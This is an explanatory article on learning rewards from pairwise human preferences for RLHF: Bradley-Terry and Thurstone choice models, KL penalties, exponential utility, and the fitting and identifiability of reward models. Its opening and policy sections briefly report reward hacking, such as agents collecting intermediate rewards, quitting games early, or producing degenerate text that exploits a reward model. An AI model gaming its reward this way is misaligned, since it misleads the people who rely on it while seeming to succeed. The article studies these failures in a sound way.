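# Learning rewards from pairwise human preferences: logistic choice models, exponential utility and risk

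## What does it mean to learn a reward from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. A video game comes with a score, but for most things people want from a machine, somebody has to define one first, which is often very hard. Researchers can instead learn the reward from comparisons. They show people two outputs at a time, ask which is better, fit a numerical reward to the answers, and then train the program on that reward. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies use it, among other methods, to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into a chatbot that answers questions.

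Writing a reward by hand is difficult even for ordinary tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough attempt at one will often score well without doing what anybody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of this failure, in which agents gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal or quit a game early to avoid losing points.

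An alternative is to learn from demonstrations, where a person performs the task and an algorithm infers a reward from the performance. This requires someone who can perform the task, which rules out demonstrations for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems trained this way struggle to do better than their demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Learning from comparisons requires people only to judge behaviour, which is easier. It relies on people being much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it formally, a point Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

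Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form of learning rewards from comparisons to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues brought it to large neural networks in 2017, with simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to a general-purpose assistant, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

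### One comparison and the three steps after it

Lambert gives a good example of a comparison in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF. In February 2025 he asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem uses neat rhyming couplets to describe a fish that finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other is looser. Its fish has three seconds of memory, so every lap of the bowl feels new, and it looks forward to fresh flakes or perhaps a castle. A reader can say which poem is better even though neither is the correct one, and that single judgement is a comparison.

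Readers could score each poem instead, but someone who gives the first poem 4 out of 5 needs some notion of what a 4 is, has to apply it consistently over hundreds of poems, and has to share it with the other readers. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains", and equally useful for learning what they preferred. Practice has gone further than that modest claim. According to Lambert, nearly everyone now trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Comparisons do lose some information, since a preference for the couplets doesn't show whether either poem is any good.

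Three steps lead from such judgements to a trained chatbot:

1. **Collect comparisons.** People see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT a team of about 40 contractors ranked answers, and a ranking of several answers breaks up into pairs.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is usually a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. An algorithm adjusts the network until the answers people chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected.
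3. **Train a policy on the reward.** The chatbot writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The main reason to learn a reward model, rather than have people judge all of the system's behaviour directly, is that people are slow and expensive. A reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to judge. By using a reward model in place of a person, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. For each judgement, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer.

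The steps don't have to run in order. Christiano and colleagues ran them all at once, so new comparisons kept correcting the reward while the agent was still learning from it. The number of steps also varies between papers. Ouyang and colleagues first train the model to imitate answers written by people, then treat collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model as a single step. The resulting model, InstructGPT, follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and Ouyang and colleagues do not equate these preferences with human values in general.

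### From choices to numbers

A comparison is a bare choice, while a reward is a number, so something has to connect the two. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If item i has reward r_i and item j has reward r_j, then

P(i is chosen over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. Suppose the rhyming goldfish poem has a reward of 3 and the forgetful goldfish poem a reward of 2. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will pick the rhyming poem 73% of the time. Judges make mistakes, hesitate and disagree with one another, and the model accounts for this by predicting that they will pick the lower-reward poem the other 27% of the time. In the model, such reversals are common when the rewards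 are close and rare when they are far apart. When the rewards are equal, a judge is equally likely to pick either poem.

Chess players know this arrangement from Elo ratings, and Christiano and colleagues draw the parallel themselves. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, and the difference between two rewards gives the chance that a person picks one clip over the other. (Other S-shaped curves would also turn a gap into a probability; the case for the logistic one rests on an assumption about the noise in people's judgements.)

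The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Adding 100 to every reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends testing the model on comparisons held back from training and on the behaviour it leads to.

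### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a rule that produces behaviour. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat, for which "turn the heater on when the room is below 70°F, otherwise off" is a complete policy. A language model's policy gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, so the same request can produce different poems. The third step of the procedure changes those probabilities.

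Training on the reward can easily change the model too much. The reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the judges saw. Lambert reports that when training pushes the model toward such text to raise the reward, the results include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. So developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference policy, and penalize the new policy for moving away from it.

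The standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, under the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If the reference policy, asked for a goldfish poem, writes couplets half the time and free verse half the time, and training changes the split to 90 to 10, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 in natural logarithms. If the reference policy writes a limerick once in a hundred requests and the new policy does so half the time, the divergence is about 1.61. The divergence is largest when the new policy often produces something the reference policy hardly ever produced.

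People loosely call KL divergence a "KL distance", but it is not a true distance because its value depends on the order of the two policies. Moving from a 50-50 split to a 90-10 split gives a divergence of 0.37, while moving back gives 0.51.

Training then aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The coefficient β sets how heavily the chatbot is penalized for moving away from its starting point. A large β keeps it close, and a small β lets it move further to increase its reward. Lambert describes a penalty of this kind as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. Notation varies between papers. Halpern and colleagues write 1/β where most authors write β, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty.

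### Gambles and attitudes to risk

Training maximises a quantity that contains an average, and an average does not show how widely rewards vary. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a reward that is either 1 or −1 with equal chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the two as equally good because their averages are the same, but a hospital or a pension fund might well not.

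An option like the second, whose outcome is random with known or estimated probabilities, is a gamble. Expected utility theory, the classical way to rank gambles, gives each outcome x a utility u(x) and ranks gambles by their average utility. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions ranks gambles this way, for some utility function u. Two of the conditions are that the person can compare any two options and does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. People who label chatbot answers may not meet these conditions, and Lambert thinks they mostly do not.

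Utilities have no natural unit, so it helps to convert them back into the units of the outcomes. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person judges exactly as good as the gamble. A person is risk-averse if their certainty equivalents are below the average outcome, risk-seeking if they are above it, and risk-neutral if they equal it. A utility curve u that flattens as x rises gives risk aversion, one that steepens gives risk-seeking, and a straight line gives risk neutrality.

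Exponential utility is the function

u(x) = (1 − e^(−a x))/a,

where the number a is the person's risk aversion. Its certainty equivalent for a random outcome X has a compact formula, the entropic certainty equivalent:

−(1/a) log E[e^(−a X)],

where E stands for the average over outcomes. Take a coin flip that pays 0 on tails and 10 on heads, with a mean of 5. At a = 0.2 the utility of 0 is 0 and the utility of 10 is about 4.32, so the flip has an average utility of 2.16. A sure payment of about 2.83 has that same utility. This person would trade the flip for any sure sum above 2.83, and so gives up more than two units of average payoff to be rid of the uncertainty. With a = −0.2 the formula gives about 7.17, and the person would turn down a sure 7 for the chance of 10.

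| Risk aversion a | Certainty equivalent of the coin flip | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.31 | strongly risk-seeking |
| −0.2 | 7.17 | risk-seeking |
| near 0 | 5.00 | risk-neutral |
| 0.2 | 2.83 | risk-averse |
| 1 | 0.69 | strongly risk-averse |

As a grows, the certainty equivalent falls towards the worst outcome, here 0. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same utility function, with positive values for risk aversion, but notes that there is no agreed sign convention. Some authors also use X for a loss instead of a gain, which changes the formula again.

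Under exponential utility, aversion to risk does not depend on how much one already has. If 100 is added to both sides of the coin, so that it pays 100 or 110, the certainty equivalent at a = 0.2 is 102.83, and the discount for risk is unchanged. According to *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026), which reviews the economics before turning to quantum computing, constant positive risk aversion leads only to the exponential function, apart from changes of scale and starting point. This property makes the mathematics easy, but it is questionable as a description of people, since it implies that a pauper and a millionaire discount the same bet by the same sum.

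Doubling the prize to 20 doubles the mean to 10, but at a = 0.2 the certainty equivalent rises only from 2.83 to 3.37. The value of a therefore means little without the units of x, and for a fitted reward the choice model sets those units.

An exponential thus appears in three places in this subject. In the Bradley-Terry model, e raised to the reward difference gives the odds that a judge picks one item over another. The randomness is in the judge's choice, and the items themselves need not involve any chance. In exponential utility, e^(−a x) describes how somebody values an uncertain outcome, even if their choices are perfectly consistent. In training with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. How consistently a judge chooses doesn't determine how the judge feels about risk, and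 neither determines the β that an engineer picks for a training run. The three can be related, but each relation needs its own assumptions.

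## Why is the chance of a choice modelled with a logistic curve?

There are two main arguments for using the logistic curve rather than another S-shaped one. In the first, a judge's impressions are noisy, and noise of a certain shape produces the curve. In the second, the same formula follows from a consistency condition on choices, with no assumption about noise. Neither argument shows that people really choose this way.

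### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

The idea of a noisy judge comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone considered observers who compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. An observer who judges the same pair twice sometimes gives different answers. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate, so a sample of handwriting looks slightly better on one occasion than on another. The observer picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment.

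Put in terms of rewards, each item has a fixed reward plus some noise that changes from one judgement to the next, and the judge picks the item with the larger total. Thurstone's noise follows the normal distribution. In the simplest of his five cases the noise is independent between items and equally spread for all of them. If that common spread (the standard deviation) is the unit of measurement, the difference between two noises has a spread of √2, and

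P(judge picks i over j) = Φ((r_i − r_j)/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If observers prefer one sample of handwriting to another 75% of the time, z is 0.674 and the two samples lie 0.95 units apart.

The assumption of equal spreads can affect the conclusions. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers, gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. The spread for B is 1.5 times the spread for A, and the spread for C is 1.5 times the spread for B. The gap between B and C is also 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Observers still prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, so anyone who assumed equal spreads would wrongly conclude that the two gaps were the same size.

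Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing of specimens that makes the noise normal, without claiming to have observed normal noise. He said experiments could test whether one spacing does this for every specimen at once. He had no proof that one does, but kept the normal curve because the resulting scale values agreed closely with his data. He later called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the method still allows checks of internal consistency.

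### The same problem in chess

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the logistic model from a different direction, in a paper on chess tournaments published in 1929 (some authors date it to 1928). Each player i has a positive strength p_i, and

P(i beats j) = p_i/(p_i + p_j).

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. The model is named after Bradley and Terry, who independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

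The reward r_i is the logarithm of the strength p_i, so p_i = e^(r_i). Substituting this into the fraction p_i/(p_i + p_j), and the same for j, then dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_i), gives 1/(1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))), which is σ(r_i − r_j).

### From Gumbel noise to the logistic curve

Thurstone's set-up also produces the logistic curve if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. A standard Gumbel variable g falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Its density is a lopsided bell with the longer tail on the right. The quickest derivation, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses, turns the choice into a race between clocks:

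1. Give each item a total V_i = r_i + g_i, with a separate draw of noise for each item. V_i is below v exactly when g_i is below v − r_i, so P(V_i ≤ v) = exp(−e^(r_i) e^(−v)).
2. Let T_i = e^(−V_i). The item with the largest total has the smallest T. Step 1 gives P(T_i > t) = exp(−e^(r_i) t), which is how long one waits for a clock that rings at random at an average rate of e^(r_i).
3. The judge picks the item whose clock rings first. The chance that clock i rings in a short interval dt around time t, while clock j is still silent, is e^(r_i) exp(−e^(r_i) t) × exp(−e^(r_j) t) dt. Adding this up over all times t gives e^(r_i)/(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)), which equals σ(r_i − r_j).

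The goldfish poems have rewards of 3 and 2, so their clocks ring at rates of about 20.1 and 7.4. The clock for the first poem rings before the other with a probability of about 20.1/27.5, or 73%.

Multiplying the noise by a factor s changes the choice probability to σ((r_i − r_j)/s). The factor 1/s is the choice precision, λ, so the log-odds of a choice are λ times the gap in reward. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) describes how a very high precision makes choices deterministic and a precision near zero makes them random. If the same λ applies to every comparison, setting it to 1 only fixes the unit of reward. But some prompts could produce much noisier judgements than others, so *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale. The same gap in reward then leads to choices nearer 50-50 on a noisier prompt.

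The noise can come from differences between people as well as from one person changing their mind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives the Bradley-Terry model for a population in which each person draws their own Gumbel noise. Thurstone had already extended his law from one observer to a group, but he thought it was safe to assume a normal curve there only if the group "is not split in some curious way".

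In 1967 Thompson and Singh gave a reason, retold by Hamilton and colleagues, why the noise might be Gumbel. Suppose an impression comes from a large number of small stimuli. If the impression is their average, it tends towards a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model, but if it is the strongest of them, it tends towards a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus, which leads to Bradley-Terry. Thurstone's model would therefore suit a judge who responds to a poem's overall quality, and Bradley-Terry one who responds to its best line. This is a plausible account of how the noise might arise, but people can fit a reward model without checking it.

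For choices between two items, the logistic curve requires even less, only that the *difference* between the two noises follows a logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) names Gumbel noise when it presents Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader model, but its formal proof assumes only a logistic difference. Different noise can produce a different curve. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that adding exponentially distributed noise to each reward produces a Laplace curve.

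### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the second argument in 1959. Under his choice axiom, removing an option doesn't change the ratio between how often people pick any two of the others. If people pick poem A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, they still pick A twice as often as B when C is removed, so A's share rises to two thirds.

Luce arrived at this by thinking about choice in stages. A person might first narrow a full set of options T to a smaller set S and then pick from S. He argued that the stages should not affect the final probabilities in a simple decision, so the chance of picking i directly from T should equal the chance of ending up in S times the chance of then picking i from S. He accepted that the intermediate sets probably matter in complicated decisions.

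Write P_T(i) for the chance of picking i from the full set, and suppose this is never zero. Luce's condition rearranges to

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over all k in S).

Let the strength p_i be P_T(i) times any positive constant, the same for every option. The constant cancels, so the chance of picking i from S is p_i divided by the total strength in S. When S contains only i and j, this is p_i/(p_i + p_j), which is Zermelo's formula. Setting p_i = e^(r_i) then gives σ(r_i − r_j), as before. The arbitrary constant in the strengths becomes an arbitrary amount added to every reward.

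### Odds multiply along a chain

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of picking A over B are e^(r_A − r_B). The odds of A over C are therefore the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, or equivalently, the log-odds add. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, each has odds of 3 to 1, so the odds of A over C are 9 to 1 and A should beat C 90% of the time. If the noise is normal, the gaps add on Thurstone's scale instead, and A should beat C about 91% of the time. The table continues the chain, with each item beating the next 75% of the time.

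| Comparison | Logistic curve | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| A over C | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| A over D | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| A over E | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The two models differ most in how often they predict upsets between items far apart. E beats A about once in 80 comparisons under the logistic curve and less than once in 280 under normal noise. A researcher would need many comparisons between such items to tell the curves apart, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Hamilton recalls being asked at a conference why he would choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone and mentioning simplicity, which didn't seem to convince the questioner.

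The logistic model can also be derived from the multiplication rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed as a principle in 1955. We can choose any item as a benchmark and define every other item's reward as its log-odds of beating the benchmark. By the rule, the log-odds of i over j are then the log-odds of i over the benchmark, r_i, plus those of the benchmark over j, −r_j, which gives r_i − r_j.

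### Other routes to the same model

Hamilton and colleagues collect some two dozen derivations, several of which ask for something quite different from a theory of judgement:

- **Counting wins.** Suppose each item's total number of wins contains everything the results can reveal about its strength. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, then reversing all three results leaves the totals unchanged, so both sets of results must be equally probable. That equality is Good's multiplication rule in another form, and only the Bradley-Terry model satisfies it.
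- **Maximum entropy.** Look for the choice probabilities that are as close to coin flips as possible, subject to each item's expected number of wins matching its actual number. The answer is again Bradley-Terry. Luce himself doubted that the principle of maximum entropy suited the study of choice.
- **Simplicity.** Among formulas that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, p_i/(p_i + p_j) has the fewest operations of any that behaves sensibly when strengths are equal, very small or very large.
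- **The first goal.** Two football teams score at random at constant rates, and the first to score wins. This is the race between clocks again. Stern showed in 1990 that Thurstone's model appears in the limit if the winner must instead reach a larger and larger number of goals.

The long list of derivations supports the model less than it seems to. Hamilton and colleagues describe some of them as close to restatements of one another. Others, such as the one based on counting wins, explain why the model ranks competitors well, but they don't show that a person comparing two chatbot answers chooses as the model predicts.

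### What the model assumes about choices

Whichever derivation one prefers, using the model means accepting several claims about judges, all of which experiments can test.

The model gives each item a single reward. A judge may care about humour, accuracy and length, but these have to combine into that one number. The model therefore rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. The three gaps in reward would all have to be positive, but they always sum to zero.

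The model also implies *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. This is because the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps, neither of which is negative, so it can't be smaller than either. Thurstone's equal-spread model has this property too. The logistic curve also gives an exact figure for how often A beats C, such as the 90% above.

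With three or more options, the model extends to Luce's rule, under which the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is available. Economists call this independence from irrelevant alternatives. If items A, B and C have strengths 9, 3 and 1, A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A judge choosing the best of all three picks A 69% of the time, B 23% and C 8%, so the odds of A over B are still 3 to 1.

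A complete ranking can be treated as a series of such choices, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. In this model, called the Plackett-Luce model, the judge picks the best item, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and so on. The order A, B, C has probability 9/13 × 3/4, or about 52%. In the race between clocks, the ranking is the order in which the clocks ring.

This assumption can fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a judge picks a poem in couplets over a poem in free verse half the time, and we add a second copy of the couplets with one word changed. If the judge is indifferent between each pair, all three poems have equal strength, so under Luce's rule the chance of picking the free verse drops from a half to a third. A real judge would more likely keep picking it about half the time and divide the other half between the two copies.

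The mistake is to give the copies independent noise, because a reader who happens to like one will like the other. Thurstone noted that impressions of two specimens can be correlated, since a generous mood can raise both and contrast between the specimens can push them apart. His simplest case sets this correlation to zero, and so does the Gumbel derivation.

No amount of pairwise data can fully test Luce's rule for larger sets. Holman and Marley found a different model that also gives the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs. It draws each item's impression from an exponential distribution with mean p_i, and the item with the largest impression is chosen. For strengths of 9, 3 and 1, this model gives the same probabilities as Luce's rule for the three pairs: 75%, 75% and 90%. When all three items are on offer, however, it gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, against 69% under Luce's rule.

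### The expected value of the best option

The race between clocks also shows how good the winning item will look on average. When several independent clocks are running, the time until any of them rings behaves like the time for a single clock whose rate is the sum of theirs, Σ e^(r_k). Translating back from times to totals, the largest total M satisfies

P(M ≤ v) = exp(−(Σ e^(r_k)) e^(−v)).

This is a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ e^(r_k), so

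E[M] = log Σ e^(r_k) + 0.577,

where 0.577 is the mean of the Gumbel noise itself and does not depend on the rewards. The expression log Σ e^(r_k) is known as the log-sum-exp. For the goldfish poems it is log(20.1 + 7.4), or 3.31, which is higher than the reward of the better poem. The additional 0.31 is what the judge gains from being able to pick the second poem on the occasions when it looks better. If the first poem's reward rises by a small amount, the log-sum-exp rises by 73% of that amount, which is exactly the chance that the judge picks it.

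The log-sum-exp has the same algebraic form as an entropic certainty equivalent with negative risk aversion. For a gamble that gives the reward of one of n equally likely items, the certainty equivalent at a = −1 is log((1/n) Σ e^(r_k)), which is the log-sum-exp minus log n. For the two poems, the certainty equivalent is 2.62, above the average reward of 2.5, as it would be for a risk-seeker. With a choice precision of λ, the log-sum-exp becomes (1/λ) log Σ e^(λ r_k), and the corresponding risk aversion is −λ.

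The expected maximum is high because the judge sees both noisy impressions before taking the better one. This would also be true of a judge who disliked risk, so the match does not mean that the judge is risk-seeking. Much the same expression gives the highest value that training with a KL penalty can reach, with an average over the reference policy's answers in place of the plain sum.

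## How is the reward fitted, and what do the comparisons pin down?

We fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.

### The loss and its gradient

For one comparison, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign means that a better fit has a lower total. Each comparison therefore adds

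−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

to the total, which is the loss that developers minimise when they train a reward model. When the items are clips of behaviour, the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap d = r_chosen − r_rejected is −(1 − σ(d)), where 1 − σ(d) is the probability the model assigned to the choice the judge did not make. Each training step therefore pushes the chosen item's reward up and the rejected item's reward down, both in proportion to 1 − σ(d).

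| Gap d before the step | Probability given to the recorded choice | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A comparison changes the rewards most when the model confidently predicted the opposite of the recorded choice. If the model is already 95% sure of the recorded choice, the rewards barely move. If it is 95% sure of the opposite choice, the gradient with respect to each reward is about twenty times larger. The size of this gradient never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of a single mislabelled comparison. In a neural network the rewards share weights, so fitting one comparison also changes the rewards of similar answers.

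### A fit by hand

Suppose judges compare three poems, 40 times for each pair. A beats B 30–10, B beats C 30–10, and A beats C 36–4.

Fitting starts with all three rewards at 0. The model then predicts that each poem will win 40 of its 80 comparisons. In the data, A won 66, B won 40 and C won 14. The push on each poem's reward, summed over all comparisons, is its actual wins minus its predicted wins, which is +26 for A, 0 for B and −26 for C. A's reward rises and C's falls until predicted and actual wins agree. Shifting the rewards so that C's is 0 gives 2.20 for A and 1.10 for B.

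These rewards, with gaps of log 3 (1.10) and log 9 (2.20), reproduce all three records exactly. An exact fit is possible only because the records obey the multiplication rule for odds.

If A instead beats C only 30–10, all three pairs have odds of 3 to 1, and no set of rewards can produce those odds. The best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are 1.51, 0.76 and 0. They predict that A beats B in 27.2 of 40 comparisons, B beats C in 27.2, and A beats C in 32.8. The fit understates the two shorter gaps and overstates the longest one, but it matches each poem's total wins.

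A fit can match every poem's total wins and still miss the preferences within pairs. If C beats A 30–10 instead, the judges' preferences form a cycle and every poem has 40 wins. The best fit then gives all three poems the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either poem winning in every pair, although the judges favored one poem 75% of the time in each.

### When the fit has no finite answer

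If A and B are the only items and A wins all 40 comparisons, the total loss keeps falling as the reward gap between them grows. It is 0.27 at a gap of 5 and 0.002 at a gap of 10. An unregularised fit therefore pushes the gap towards infinity.

With more items, a 40–0 record may still allow a finite best fit. Whether it does depends on the graph with an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten at least once. A finite best fit exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that the arrows lead from any item to any other, possibly through several steps. Otherwise, some group of items has never lost to the rest, and raising the whole group's rewards together always improves the fit.

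Suppose the A–B record changes to 40–0 and the other two original records stay the same. B never beats A, but B has beaten C and C has beaten A, so the graph is still strongly connected. The fitted rewards for A, B and C are 3.39, 0.77 and 0, and the model gives A a 93% chance of beating B. If A also beats C 40–0, no arrow leads to A and its fitted reward grows without limit.

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves a general version for trainable models. If a finite set of preferences has no noise or contradictions, and the model can order every pair correctly, then multiplying all the model's scores by an ever larger factor brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

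The usual remedies for a one-sided record are to cap the rewards, penalize large ones, or add a few imaginary results. Adding half a win to each side of a 40–0 record gives a reward gap of log(40.5/0.5), or 4.39, while adding a full win to each side gives 3.71. The data don't determine which gap is right, so its size depends partly on the remedy.

This matters for language models, because most answers in their datasets appear in only a few comparisons and nearly every answer has a record like 1–0. The rewards stay finite because answers share the network's weights and developers stop training after a while, so both the sharing and the stopping point affect how large the fitted gaps become.

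### The constant and the scale

Even a perfect fit leaves two things undetermined. One is the additive constant. Language models have a separate constant for each prompt, because judges normally compare only answers to the same prompt. We could add 10 to the reward of every answer to a question about goldfish, and nothing to the answers to a question about tax, without changing any predicted choice. A reward model still gives specific rewards for both prompts, but their relative level comes from the network's structure and training, not from the judgements. An objective that penalises risk across prompts can depend on this level. Comparing answers to different prompts would link the constants, but judges would then have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than good tax advice.

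The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. The probability of a choice depends on λ times the reward gap, where λ is the choice precision, so the data identify only the product. Judges with a precision of 1 and a gap of 1.10 pick the better item 75% of the time, and so do judges with a precision of 2 and a gap of 0.55. The first group sees a bigger difference but chooses more erratically. Fixing λ at 1 therefore doesn't establish that the fitted gaps are the right ones for weighing gambles.

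### What unlimited comparisons could determine

The reward is more ambiguous when behaviour unfolds over time, because judges see whole stretches of behaviour while the reward applies to single steps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain undetermined even with infinite data. An agent moves between states and collects a reward for each move. A stretch of behaviour is worth the sum of its rewards, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of g, a discount factor below 1. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce the same data.

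Comparisons often don't reveal *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a complete, endless run, the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. If Φ is the same for every possible starting state, all runs shift by the same amount and no comparison between them changes, even though the reward for nearly every step may have changed.

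| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noise-free comparisons of any stretches | Rewards for impossible moves; always the scale, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
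| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete runs, and also the scale |

In the first row even the additive constant is known, because the data include comparisons between a single step and an empty stretch, which is worth zero. Comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the constant, because adding the same amount to every step raises the value of both clips equally.

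The table also shows that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. A judge who never made mistakes would always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which gives the order of the three but not the distances between them. How often a noisy judge gets a pair in the wrong order shows how far apart the two options are.

For these results, Skalse and colleagues make the strong assumptions that judges follow the logistic rule exactly and that λ is already known. The second assumption is why the scale is missing from the first two rows. They stress that the conclusions depend heavily on the precise form of the noise.

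Most of this ambiguity is harmless if developers only want the best policy for the environment in which they collected the data. The exception is the ambiguity left by noise-free comparisons, which matters when outcomes are random. Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not determine whether a sure B is better than an even chance of A or C. Moving an agent to a new environment creates another problem, because the agent may reach states about which the original data contained no information.

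### How many comparisons are enough?

With a finite dataset, the fitted reward also has ordinary statistical error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound this error under the following assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the prompt and answer. For a language model, these could be the outputs of the network with its last layer removed.
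- The list of features has length at most L, the list of weights has length at most B, and the weights sum to zero.
- Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a choice precision of 1.

Suppose the dataset holds n comparisons that between them cover every direction in which the weights could vary. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps over the compared pairs is at most

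C × √((k + log(1/δ)) / (κ² n)), where κ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB))

and C is a fixed constant. Halving the error bound takes four times as many comparisons. The bound also gets worse quickly as the possible range of rewards grows, with 1/κ about 5 when LB is 1 and about 150 when LB is 5. Near-certain choices say little about the exact size of a gap. The poems show the same effect on a small scale. Taken alone, a 30–10 record gives the gap with a standard error of about 0.37, while a 36–4 record gives it with one of about 0.53, from the same number of comparisons.

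The bound covers the pairs that judges compared, but training a policy on the reward favors the highest-scoring answers, whether or not judges compared them. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which picking the answer with the highest fitted reward yields, on average, at least 0.1 units less true reward than picking the best answer, however large the dataset. The danger lies in answers that the data hardly cover, because an answer that happened to win its only comparison can get a very high fitted reward.

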